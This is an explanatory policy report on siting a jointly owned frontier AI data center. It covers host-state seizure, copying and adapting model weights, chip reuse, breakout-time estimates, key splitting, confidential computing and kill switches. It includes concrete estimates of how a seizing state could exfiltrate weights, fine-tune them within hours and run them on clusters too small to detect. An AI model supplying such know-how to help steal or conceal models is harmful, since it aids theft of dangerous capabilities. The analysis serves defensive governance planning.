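# Where to put a jointly held AI data center: the risk of seizure by the host country and the choice of neutral jurisdictions

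## Shared AI data centers and the countries they would stand in

A jointly held AI data center would be a site full of AI computers that several governments, or investors from several countries, own and control together. Researchers propose such sites mainly because they fear that a single country will otherwise control the most capable AI of the day, known as frontier AI. Nobody has publicly built one for frontier AI. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) noted that no international organization ran a frontier AI effort and that, as far as the public knew, no national government did either.

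Under every proposal, the data center has to stand on some country's territory, and that country is the host state. Suppose that nine governments own the center and each holds one piece of the key to its contents, so that none of them can open it alone. If they build it in one of the nine countries, that country's government still controls the road to the building, the power line and the local police. If they build it in a tenth country, a government with no piece of the key controls them. The American plan of 1946 for international ownership of atomic plants also had to settle whose territory the plants would stand on. Most of the evidence on how host states behave comes from other kinds of shared property, such as gold, uranium plants, laboratories and payment systems.

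### What the building contains

Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images and permits, treats a group of neighbouring buildings as one data center if it has a common owner or operator and runs chips specialised for AI. As a rule of thumb, the buildings must be less than 10 km apart. "Compute" means both the chips with their supporting machines and the amount of calculation they can do.

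Most of the cost of building an AI data center is for computing equipment. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024) estimated that a European project would need €13 billion for chips, €5 billion for the network that links them, and €6.5 billion for buildings, cooling and power equipment. An organization can use chips it does not own. At Colossus 2, a very large site in Memphis, Tennessee, SpaceXAI owns the chips, and Anthropic and Cursor also use them, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). A jointly held center would add several governments to such an arrangement, and perhaps a foreign host state.

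Those chips produce a model, and the valuable part of a model is its weights, the numbers it learned in training. *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, an essay the policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote after leaving OpenAI, describes weights as "just a list of numbers". Anyone with the list and enough compute can run the model. A thief can copy the list and leave the original in place, so the owners may not notice the theft.

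Training a model takes thousands of chips working on one calculation for weeks or months, constantly exchanging results and gradually adjusting the weights. Running the model afterwards (inference) takes far fewer chips for any one answer. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) points out that the cost of inference grows with the number of users in each country, while the cost of training is the same however many people use the result. Governments therefore gain most by sharing the cost of training, but a training site is also the hardest kind to split among them.

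Researchers disagree about how hard it is to split a jointly held project's chips between countries. Juijn and colleagues reject giving every member state a share of the machines, because chips that are far apart cannot exchange data fast enough, which they think makes training unacceptably inefficient. Abecassis and colleagues, writing a year later, think a project can use compute in several places and that concentrating it will keep only a marginal performance advantage. If Abecassis and colleagues are right, owners can more easily avoid depending on one host. But neither group proposes a site in every member state.

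### Where the proposals would put the machines

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes the most specific terms in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organization Forethought. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. MacAskill models the project on Intelsat, the treaty organization that built a worldwide satellite network from the 1960s. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Half of the compute would be in the United States and half on the territory of other founders. The draft treaty does not divide that second half among them, so it could all go to one country.

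MacAskill gives two reasons for the American half. It would make the project attractive to Washington, whose participation he considers essential, and electricity is generally cheaper and easier to expand there than in the other likely founding countries. But the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone, and he worries about a case in which it "takes full control of the data centres after creating AGI". He proposes two safeguards. The leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches that can stop the machines remotely. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. He proposes the second safeguard only "if technically feasible", and he expects many of his specifics to be wrong.

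Juijn and colleagues, who work at a Brussels think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations, proposed a European project modeled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund together. They would gather the researchers in one hub and put the chips on one to five separate campuses with fast links between them. Each campus would need plenty of land, steady clean power such as hydroelectric or nuclear, strong internet connections and good transport. They want strict security against spies and thieves, but pay much less attention to the risk that a member state might turn on its partners. Separating the researchers from the chips could still help in that case, because a host state can put pressure only on the people within its reach.

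The blueprint, by 29 authors largely from European and Canadian institutions and the University of Oxford, starts from a different fear. It is written for "bridge powers," countries with AI talent and resources but too little money to keep up with the United States and China on their own. It recommends a few core facilities, fewer than the number of participating states, and as little use as possible of compute that is foreign-owned or located outside the partnership. Renting abroad is acceptable at first, but the authors expect the vulnerabilities to grow. Of all the proposals, this one gives the clearest warning against a host country that is not also an owner.

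Bostrom's version replaces the treaty with a company whose shares would be sold to investors all over the world, including rival governments. He works through an American example, but says that any technologically capable country could be the host, or that several countries could each host their own company. The company would place a significant portion of its data centers abroad, as far as security allowed, because the host government would have less reason to attempt a confiscation that would miss important assets. If the United States broke its promises to investors, other countries could "as a last resort" seize the machines on their own soil. He also suggests remote kill switches that would work only if enough countries acted together.

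Bostrom treats placing machines on foreign soil as protection, while Abecassis and colleagues treat it as a risk. Both can be right because they address different threats. Keeping machines abroad helps an owner who fears its home government but hurts one who fears foreign governments. A project with nine owners includes both kinds, so any site will reassure some and worry others. None of the four proposals chooses a location for its neutrality, in the sense of a settled policy of staying out of other states' wars. MacAskill picks countries that already share intelligence or are essential to the chip industry, and the two groups with partnerships in mind pick members of those partnerships.

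### The size of a site in 2026

The usual measure of an AI data center is IT power, the electricity its computing equipment can draw, in megawatts (MW). In late November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 was the largest in the world at 1,246 MW, followed by a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana (1,037 MW) and one that Oracle runs for OpenAI at Abilene, Texas (824 MW). Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50 percent to these figures. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a ranking of 6 November that still had New Carlisle in first place, puts the city of San Diego's average draw at about 800 MW.

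Colossus 2 had cost $35.8 billion by August 2026, when its capacity was 946 MW, and Epoch AI projected a total of $58.0 billion for 1,531 MW in the first quarter of 2027. Both figures work out to about $38 billion per gigawatt, the same as the construction cost of a typical one-gigawatt site in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, which adds $0.9 billion a year to operate it.

The proposals are small beside these numbers. Juijn and colleagues estimated that 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, drawing 470 MW, would make Europe competitive by 2026. Colossus 2 alone now has more than two and a half times that power. If the Europeans spread their machines evenly over five campuses, each would have about 94 MW. Abecassis and colleagues projected in November 2025 that the hardware of the leading cluster would cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. Their figures exclude buildings, but even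 allowing for that, the market passed the 2028 projection within a year.

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site doubles every seven months, and the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. At that rate of doubling, a site that holds the record today would have less than a third of the record capacity a year from now. A site seized by the host state would therefore quickly fall behind the largest ones. The owners would also have to keep expanding to keep up, and few small countries could add power that fast. Most of the 99 sites Epoch AI tracks, including the five largest, are in the United States, though its coverage is meant to include foreign sites.

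### What a host state can do

Discussions of host-country risk often consider only seizure, in which the host state takes control of a site or its contents against the owners' will. Police or soldiers can do this in an afternoon if the guards do not resist. The host then has the buildings, the chips and the stored data, but it cannot yet use the model if the stored weights are encrypted and the pieces of the key are abroad.

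A host that seizes a data center may not be able to use it. It could run the owners' model if it has readable weights, or it could run its own model on the chips. Either way, it needs electricity, engineers and software that the chips will accept. MacAskill fears that the United States might seize a site and then use it. A host that cannot use the site still deprives the owners of it, which may be all it wanted.

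A host can also shut the site down without a key, by cutting its electricity or network connection or by ordering the operator to stop. It may instead freeze the property, which means forbidding the owners by legal order to move or use it while they keep title. In some cases another country could also shut the site down. SpaceXAI installed gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state line in Mississippi, and a jointly held center near a border could similarly depend on electricity from a country that is neither its host nor one of its owners.

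The host's least visible option is compelled access, in which the owners keep the site but the host orders the people there to hand over data, unlock a machine, or say nothing about an inspection. Some governments already have legal powers close to this. Bostrom mentions the Defense Production Act, which lets the American government force companies to disclose their capabilities and give its orders priority, and he thinks investors could reasonably fear expropriation in all but name. A host with physical access could also tamper without issuing any order, and owners elsewhere might never find out. Abecassis and colleagues list inserted vulnerabilities and manipulated model behavior among the risks of using foreign compute providers.

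A sceptic could object to all of these proposals that the host country's physical control of the site overrides any division of keys among the owners. This is plainly true of shutting the data center down, since no division of keys keeps electricity flowing, and of seizing the buildings and chips. It is much less clear that the host could use the data center, because it may need something that it cannot get by force on its own territory. Whether it could compel access depends on who works at the site, what they can unlock, and where the other key holders live.

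Brundage takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that people should try hard to separate where AI capabilities are from who has power over them, and that a project can concentrate the capabilities while spreading the power. His example is CERN, which sits in one place and answers to many governments. The example is weaker than he suggests, because a physics laboratory holds little that a host would want to take. But he also puts secure chips and data centers before any pooling of capabilities, so he in effect concedes that the separation needs hardware that does not yet exist at scale. Abecassis and colleagues also write that their distrust of foreign compute could soften if better hardware security made it much harder for a provider to exploit physical access.

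Bostrom's argument about assets abroad is another objection to the sceptic's claim, since a host that could seize and hold the site may still decide that doing so is not worthwhile. The claim therefore holds only if the host could do something valuable or dangerous with what it took before the owners could respond, and would expect to gain more than it lost. If a host could hold the site for months without running the owners' model or putting the chips to serious use, while the owners carried on elsewhere, the claim would be true only of the host's power to switch the site off.

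## Working out what a host country could take

A host country that seizes a data center controls some of its assets much more fully than others, so the owners have to judge each asset separately. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (Brookings Institution, 2026) counts chips, software, training data and model weights among the valuable assets at a site abroad. A host would also get the land and the power supply, and some control over the staff and the running service.

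### What the host gets with the building

Land and power are the easiest to take because the host already controls them, and it can use them at once if nobody has damaged the equipment. That equipment includes a substation, cooling units and backup generators, which usually run on diesel, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that when the chips are together in one facility, an operator can cut the power to all of them from a single point. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that this means disconnecting both the main and backup supplies.

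The equipment is also easy to damage. Brookings warns that disabling the cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East. The strikes interrupted power and set off fire suppression systems, which caused water damage.

The host can stop the service within minutes. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to frontier AI without warning or contractual remedy. Taking over the service is harder, because the host would need readable model weights and the owners could meanwhile move their customers to another site.

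Weights are quick to copy. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Meta on a model with 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At one byte per parameter, the file is 2 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in under three minutes. Once the host has a readable copy, the owners cannot get it back. Other countries may also obtain a copy. Yusuf Mahmood of the research organization RAND told Transformer, an AI news publication, that weights would be "significantly harder" to secure at sites outside the United States.

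A host could take training data and code out of the building in the same way, and if it had its own AI program, it could use them within days. The code is valuable because it contains solutions that took other people months to find. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the Korean software company Lablup, gives examples from the training of a model called Solar Open. Training slowed by 22 percent when the developers went from 16 servers to 60, and they had to tune the software repeatedly to recover the speed. Fixing one small programming fault made training 13.7 percent faster, and fixing another made it 14.5 percent faster.

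The host can question or detain the staff, or order them to work, but it cannot copy what they know. Its own citizens will probably stay, while foreign engineers may leave if they can. The host could also lose outside support, because the operator's home government could order the operator to stop helping after a seizure. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Yi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 775 data center projects outside the United States and concluded that building locally does not guarantee a country's independence if foreign companies run the site.

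### Why chips are the hardest asset to protect

The owners can make stolen weights useless by withholding the decryption key, but an ordinary AI chip works without any secret from them. It is also useful for almost any large calculation. Nvidia advertises its H100 for training and running AI, scientific computing and data analysis, in anything from a small company's system to a very large cluster. A host could erase the disks, install a new operating system and publicly available drivers, and run its own model. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the manufacturer would probably have to build in features such as a license that the chip needs to keep running, so owners who want them would have to decide before they buy.

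Signed firmware may be only a weak obstacle to a host that seizes the chips. Firmware is the basic software stored on a chip, and Nvidia's chips run only versions with the company's digital signature. The host therefore couldn't change the firmware, but the installed version would keep working. Nvidia could withhold updates, which would matter most for new chips. In 2025, the Solar Open developers had persistent trouble with Nvidia's B200 because some programming tools did not yet support it. If the chips had been on the market for two or three years, the host could probably manage with the software it already had.

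China is a large-scale example of AI chips running without the manufacturer's support. The United States banned sales of the H100 to China in September 2022, and Nvidia cannot legally repair the banned chips there. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) reports that, according to industry sources who spoke to Reuters, H100s and older A100s in China had been running around the clock for years. About a dozen firms make a living from the repairs, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's claim that unsupported use is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically".

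The host could also move chips off the site. Brookings considers H100s portable enough to smuggle, while the much larger processors made by Cerebras are harder to steal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) judges that inspectors could easily find a data center with 100,000 chips, might or might not find one with 1,000, and would start to have real difficulty below 100. A host could therefore scatter the chips in small lots that the owners would struggle to trace. But to train a large model, it would have to keep the chips together in a place that the owners could find and perhaps attack.

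### What limits the host afterwards

Large groups of AI chips break down often. In a training job on about 32,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues found that hardware caused 78 percent of the interruptions, most often through faults in the chips' memory. Meta's engineers still kept the job running 95 to 97 percent of the time. At 100,000 chips, the researchers put the rate at one failure every 18 minutes. In ordinary training, all the chips have to wait when one fails, and restarting that many can take ten minutes, which leaves only eight minutes of work in every 18, or 44 percent of the time. The Meta team raised the share of time spent working to 80 percent by dividing the chips into groups that each hold a full copy of the model, so that only the group with the fault has to restart.

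Lablup's figures from a much smaller system are similar. It recorded 17 failures in 55 days among 504 B200s. At that rate, 100,000 chips would have a failure about every 23 minutes. Three of the 63 servers accounted for over half the times operators kept a server out of a job. A host could gain a lot by finding its few worst machines, if its engineers knew how.

Some faults take skill to find. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions in which chips had produced wrong numbers to seven machines. The investigations took from several hours to several days. In the Korean project, five organizations, including Nvidia's Korean branch and the storage supplier, shared the monitoring. They had to work together to explain a storage slowdown that appeared with 60 servers but had not shown up in tests with two to four. A host that has never run a large cluster would have to learn to find such faults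 during a crisis, probably without the suppliers' help.

Spare parts are less of a problem at first, because the host can take them from the seized hardware. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studied a system of 1,168 chips at the University of Illinois. One fault in a chip's control processor took a server offline for 23 hours. The paper projected that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to cover failures. A host with 100,000 chips could run 85,000 of them and strip the rest for parts.

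Repairs matter more as the months pass. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM as reporting hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many failures needing repair by the supplier. If those rates applied to every chip, 2,000 to 5,000 out of 100,000 would fail each month. One of the Chinese repair firms, with a test room for 256 servers, fixes up to 500 a month. But even a host that repaired nothing would have between 76 and 90 percent of its chips working after five and a half months.

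The site also needs electricity and cooling throughout. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 MW. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by about 1.74 to allow for the rest of the computing equipment, then by 1.2 to 1.4 for cooling and other losses. That gives roughly 122 MW of IT power and 146 to 171 MW for the whole site. A host with a working grid can supply this. A host relying on diesel would burn about 900,000 liters a day to run a 150 MW site, at a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour. Cooling caused only two of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues counted, but the owner was maintaining that data center.

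### Breakout time

The term "breakout time" comes from nuclear arms control, where it means the time a country needs to make enough bomb-grade uranium for one weapon. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) applies it to the time an actor would need to carry out a prohibited AI activity. For a host that has seized a data center, it is the time needed to do something dangerous with what it took. If that means training a new model, the main part is simple to calculate:

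breakout time = calculation needed ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilization)

Suppose the host wants to do a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, half the size at which MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought would require a member country to get the project's permission. If the host has 100,000 chips with a maximum speed of 10^15 operations a second each, and the run achieves 35 percent of that speed on average (its utilization), the host gets 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second. The run takes about 14 million seconds, or 165 days. With a million chips it takes about 17 days.

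The speed is right for an H100 doing arithmetic with 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's specification gives 1,979 trillion operations a second, but the University of Tübingen's *H100*, a guide for users of its computing cluster, notes that this figure assumes sparsity, a method of skipping zeros, and that the speed is half as high without it. The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training now uses. At that speed, the same run would take 84 days on 100,000 chips and about eight days on a million.

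Failures lengthen these times. If 35 percent is the utilization only while the job is running, the time the chips spend waiting for restarts has to be added. For 100,000 chips the results are:

| Conditions | Days with 16-bit numbers | Days with 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| No allowance for failures | 165 | 84 |
| 2 to 5 percent of chips fail each month, with no repairs | 175 to 194 | 86 to 90 |
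| Job runs 80 percent of the time, as with Meta's new method | 207 | 104 |
| Job runs 44 percent of the time, as with ordinary restarts | 376 | 190 |

The skill of the host's engineers therefore matters more than the supply of spare parts. For the same reason, the owners' training code is worth stealing, since it may include a recovery method like Meta's. The table leaves out preparation time. Before training can start, the host has to collect data, install its software and find out why the first attempts fail. On Solar Open, a data-loading fault at one point made start-up take more than eight hours. A few weeks of preparation would add modestly to the total time on 100,000 chips, but could take longer than the training itself on a million.

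Sites of that size are already under development. Epoch AI projected that the Abilene site would reach the equivalent of a million H100s in November 2026. Stargate UAE, which the Emirati company G42 owns and OpenAI is to use, was due to have the equivalent of 250,000 H100s by December 2026 and 2 million by 2028. At Epoch AI's 8-bit speed, 250,000 H100s would complete the run in about 33 days if nothing went wrong.

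If the host can read the model's weights, it can skip the original training, which shortens the time much further. Training takes roughly six operations per token, or fragment of a word, for each active parameter, meaning each parameter used to process that token. Salpekar and colleagues consider models with up to 900 billion active parameters. Adapting a model of that size to a new purpose with 10 billion tokens of examples would take about 5.4 × 10^22 operations, roughly one nine-thousandth of the full training run. The 100,000 chips could do it in 26 minutes, and 1,000 chips in less than two days.

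Running the model takes even fewer chips. The 2 terabytes of weights in the earlier example would fit into the memory of four servers with eight H100s each, though running the model would also take some extra memory. Those 32 chips could produce several thousand tokens a second at best, which is far too little to serve a country but may be enough for a small team of specialists. Inspectors would start to have difficulty once the number of chips fell to 100, and 32 is well below that. A host that copied the weights and moved a few servers elsewhere could keep using the model after the owners had cut off or destroyed the data center. Shutting the site down would help only if the owners did it before the host had a readable copy.

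## Deciding what keys, secure chips and kill switches can protect

A host that obtains readable weights can adapt the model within hours, so the owners have to encrypt the weights before a seizure begins. The key is typically 32 bytes, compared with 2 terabytes for the weights in the earlier example. The owners then have to decide who holds the key.

### Dividing a key among governments

If one government keeps the key, its partners depend on it. If every government has a copy, any of them can read the weights, including the host if it is an owner. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, avoids both problems by splitting the key into shares, a set number of which are needed to rebuild it. MacAskill names it in a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* as one method the nine founders could use.

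Suppose the secret is the number 5. Whoever divides it picks a second number at random, say 3, and uses the two to draw a straight line:

y = 5 + 3x

The secret is 5, the height of the line at x = 0. The first government's key share is the height at x = 1, which is 8. The second's is the height at x = 2, which is 11, and the third's is the height at x = 3, which is 14. Any two governments can recover the secret, because two points determine a line. For example, the first and third can calculate that the line rises by 6 between x = 1 and x = 3, or 3 per step, so its height at x = 0 is 8 − 3 = 5.

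The first government knows only that the line passes through 8 at x = 1. A line can do that from any starting height with the right slope, so one share does not reveal the secret. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a very large prime number, because with ordinary numbers a share could reveal something about the secret. For example, if everyone knew that the secret and the slope were both positive, a government with a share of 8 would know that the secret was less than 8.

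A threshold of three needs a curve with an x² term, which three points determine, and a threshold of six needs powers up to x⁵. Each share is as large as the secret, so splitting the weights directly would mean sending every founder 2 terabytes. It makes more sense to encrypt the weights once and split the key.

Under MacAskill's rule that any six of the nine founders can decrypt the weights together, there are 84 possible groups of six, and 56 of them include the United States. The United States would need five partners, and any six of the other eight founders could decrypt the weights without it. Any four founders could block decryption by refusing, and the group could lose three key shares and still recover the key.

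This fits poorly with the rest of the treaty. Forethought's draft requires two-thirds of the votes, as well as two-thirds of the founders, to release the weights. The United States has 52 percent of the votes, so the others can never reach two-thirds without it. It would therefore have a legal veto over a release that six of its partners could carry out anyway. The United States could fix this by asking to hold a second key that must be used together with the divided one. The partners might accept, since the second key would let it block decryption but not carry it out alone.

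The shares also have to be out of the host's reach. If several founders' key holders work at the site, the host can detain them and demand their shares. A host that owns no share would need to obtain six, but the United States as host would need only five more because it already has one.

### From encrypted storage to a working chip

A divided key best protects a model that nobody is using, such as a backup or a finished model in storage. Ordinary chips cannot compute with encrypted weights, so the site has to decrypt the weights before running the model.

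Training makes this harder because the weights keep changing. The site regularly saves copies so it can restart after a failure. At the rate the Meta team gave for 100,000 chips, one failure every 18 minutes, the site would have 80 failures a day, and six governments could not approve every restart. They would more likely release a working key for a fixed period, such as a day, and leave it in the machines. During that period, the security of the weights at the site depends on the machines rather than on the founders' agreement.

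Chip makers offer a partial solution called confidential computing. The processor encrypts a region of memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so even someone who controls the server's operating system sees only scrambled data. Remote attestation also lets outsiders verify what the chip is running. The chip measures its software and settings and signs the result with a private key that the manufacturer built in. The owners check the signature from abroad, and their computers send the working key only if the chip is genuine and runs the approved software. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a successful demonstration of this identity check on Nvidia's H100 for AI security.

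The protection gets thinner as the weights move through the machine:

1. On the disk, the weights are encrypted and the host can do nothing with them.
2. In the server's main memory, the main processor's confidential-computing feature has to protect them.
3. On the link between the server and an H100, the data travels encrypted.
4. In the H100's own memory, the data is readable. Nvidia relies on the difficulty of reaching memory that sits in the same sealed package as the processor.
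5. On the direct links between H100s, the data is also readable. Nvidia added encryption there in its next generation of chips, called Blackwell.

A very large model does not fit on one chip, so its weights and intermediate results constantly travel between chips and between servers. The owners need newer hardware that encrypts the traffic between chips, and they also have to encrypt the network between servers.

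Chipmakers do not claim that confidential computing will stop someone who controls the building. Nvidia excludes the most sophisticated physical attacks from the threats it designed the H100 to resist. Intel and AMD, which make the main processors in most AI servers, also say their protections do not cover such attacks. In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat these protections on current processors. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that it may be impossible to keep weights from a determined state without a government's help. At a seized site, the host government would be best placed to give that help, but it is also the one that has taken the weights.

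Attestation also depends on the manufacturer. Owners who check an H100's signature are trusting the records of Nvidia, an American company. If the United States is the host, it can use the legal powers that worry Bostrom to press Nvidia for help. A small neutral state has no such power over Nvidia and would have to defeat the hardware itself. Confidential computing therefore protects a site abroad better than one in the United States, where MacAskill wants half the compute.

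A chip's working memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, which helps the owners. A host that wants readable weights has to seize the site while it is running and keep it running. If guards or engineers shut the machines down first, the host gets only the encrypted copies on the disks. Cutting the electricity to force the owners out would also destroy the readable copy. The owners can restore the model elsewhere if they have kept a recent encrypted backup.

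The owners would not have to trust the chips at all if the model could run entirely on encrypted numbers. Fully homomorphic encryption lets the machine add and multiply encrypted numbers without the key, and the owners decrypt only the result. But it is still extremely slow. In published demonstrations from 2024, a language model with about 110 million parameters took between half a minute and ten minutes to process a short passage on one to four AI chips. Without encryption, one chip does this in a fraction of a second. The demonstrations encrypted only the text and left the weights readable, and encrypting the weights too takes more computation. Even if encryption slowed the calculation only a thousandfold, the 165-day training run would take about 450 years.

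### Stopping the machines from abroad

A host that cannot read the weights still has working chips, which kill switches are meant to disable. The main designs differ in what happens when the host disconnects the site, which is probably one of the first things it would do.

| Design | If the host cuts the site's connections | If the owners use it by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Owners send a command to stop | The command does not arrive | They restart the site |
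| Chips need a license that the owners keep renewing | The chips stop when the license runs out | They renew the license |
| Owners destroy their chips | It works only if they can trigger it without the usual connections | They have to buy new chips |

A license is the best of these protections against isolation, because the host can use the chips only until it expires. It also stops the site if a cable stays broken for that long. If 100,000 H100s need 165 days for a large training run, a one-week license stops the host after about 4 percent of the work, which is reasonable protection for the chips. Licenses protect readable weights poorly, because the same chips could adapt a large model in 26 minutes, and a license short enough to prevent that would halt the site after half an hour of network trouble.

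Sharma (2026) writes in *'Kill switch'*, a newspaper column on the politics of chips, that remote disabling usually works through software, firmware or licensing, and that commercial chips that operate independently usually have no such switch. Sharma found no widely documented case of Nvidia, AMD or Intel acknowledging that it had remotely disabled commercial chips over an export violation, so a jointly held center would be relying on a mechanism with almost no public record of use.

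If each of MacAskill's nine founders could use the kill switches alone, the host could not prevent a shutdown by winning over some of its partners. But every extra holder could also make a mistake, lose the code to a hacker or use the switch as a threat. If each founder had a 1 percent chance of wrongly stopping the site in a given year, and their errors were unrelated, the chance that at least one did so would be nearly 9 percent. Requiring two founders to act together would reduce the chance of a wrongful shutdown to about a third of 1 percent. In a crisis, however, their errors could well be related, because the leaders would be reading the same alarming reports.

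Stopping the machines should require approval from fewer founders than decrypting the weights, because the owners can undo a mistaken shutdown, losing only time, but can't undo a mistaken decryption. If both required six approvals, any four founders, including the host itself, could protect a host that had broken the agreement by refusing to approve a shutdown.

Forethought concedes in a footnote that the United States plausibly would not accept kill switches. The footnote describes a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the AI chips and can destroy its own at any time if it thinks the others are breaking the agreement. It does not specify the fractions. If ownership followed the treaty's equity shares, the eight founders other than the United States would own 15 percent of the chips. Even if all of those chips were in the American half,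 destroying them would leave 70 percent of that half intact. A training run that took 165 days on the whole American half would then take 236. The threat would be serious only if the partners owned a much larger share of the chips than of the project.

*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* goes further and proposes giving states collective off-switches for compute that an international body monitors and controls. The states could use them against the body itself, and in extreme cases a single state could intervene alone. This addresses the fear that the body becomes too powerful, but it makes it even more important to establish accurately who did what, because a state might act on a false suspicion.

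### Location checks and remote disabling, 2025–2026

American lawmakers have been debating remote controls on chips for another purpose, to stop smuggling to China. The outcome will affect what owners of a joint center can buy. In 2025, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, planned a bill to track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. Foster also cosponsors the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which focuses on tracking.

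An early text of the act, published by the House China Select Committee, called for a study of ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. The version Huizenga (2026) offered in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, is more cautious. It provides that nothing in the section directs the Commerce Secretary to require a kill switch, geofencing (limiting a chip to certain places) or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. It also exempts chips inside the United States.

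Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, from August 2025, argues strongly against such controls, saying that built-in switches would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would create single points of failure. Its main precedent is the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device from 1993 that gave the government a way to read messages. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it. Nvidia published the statement shortly after Chinese regulators summoned its executives over possible tracking functions in its H20 chips, according to *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* in Tom's Hardware.

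The company objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent, but accepts optional software that the user controls. Its objection therefore applies only in part to a jointly held center, where the owners are the users and would install the switch themselves. The switch would still be a single point of failure, because a hacker who obtained it could stop every machine in the center. The Chinese reaction also suggests that a host might object to a foreign-controlled switch on its territory, particularly if its own hospitals or ministries used the center.

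Tracking is less drastic. Its most demanding form uses signal delay to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. Light travels 300 km in a thousandth of a second, so a round trip of four thousandths means the chip is at most 600 km away. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, found this to be the cheapest option as well. The act would accept inspections or company declarations instead.

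The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He said they had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

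*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia announced that cloud providers outside the United States that specialize in AI chips must install its Fleet Intelligence software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* puts its coverage at more than 100,000 chips and notes that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for refusing. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says the program runs on the servers, reads data without changing anything and reports to Nvidia's cloud service. A host could stop the reports by disconnecting the site or reinstalling the software. The loss of reports would alert the owners but give them no means of stopping the chips.

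Congress is close to making location checks law. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defense bill. Both chambers still had to pass the bill, but they have passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

These measures would do little against a seizure. A location check catches chips that someone has moved, but a host that takes over a data center can leave the chips where they are. They would keep passing the check unless the host disconnected them. The exemption for chips in the United States also means the checks would not cover the most likely host of a large center. Infobae notes that the act would not disable a diverted chip either.

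Foster plans a stricter bill for next year that would require advanced chips to have a license to operate and to verify it before connecting. That would bring the technology closer to what joint owners need. But if the American government issued the licenses, it could shut down every center that used American chips. The other owners would have some protection against a seizure abroad but none against a seizure by the United States, the risk that led MacAskill to propose kill switches.

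### Coded locks on nuclear weapons in allied countries

The United States has kept nuclear bombs in allied countries since the 1950s. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the weapons assigned to NATO. These locks, called permissive action links, prevent a weapon from arming until someone enters the correct code. On later designs, too many wrong attempts disable the weapon. The United States controls the codes, so a host country that seized a bomb could not simply use it.

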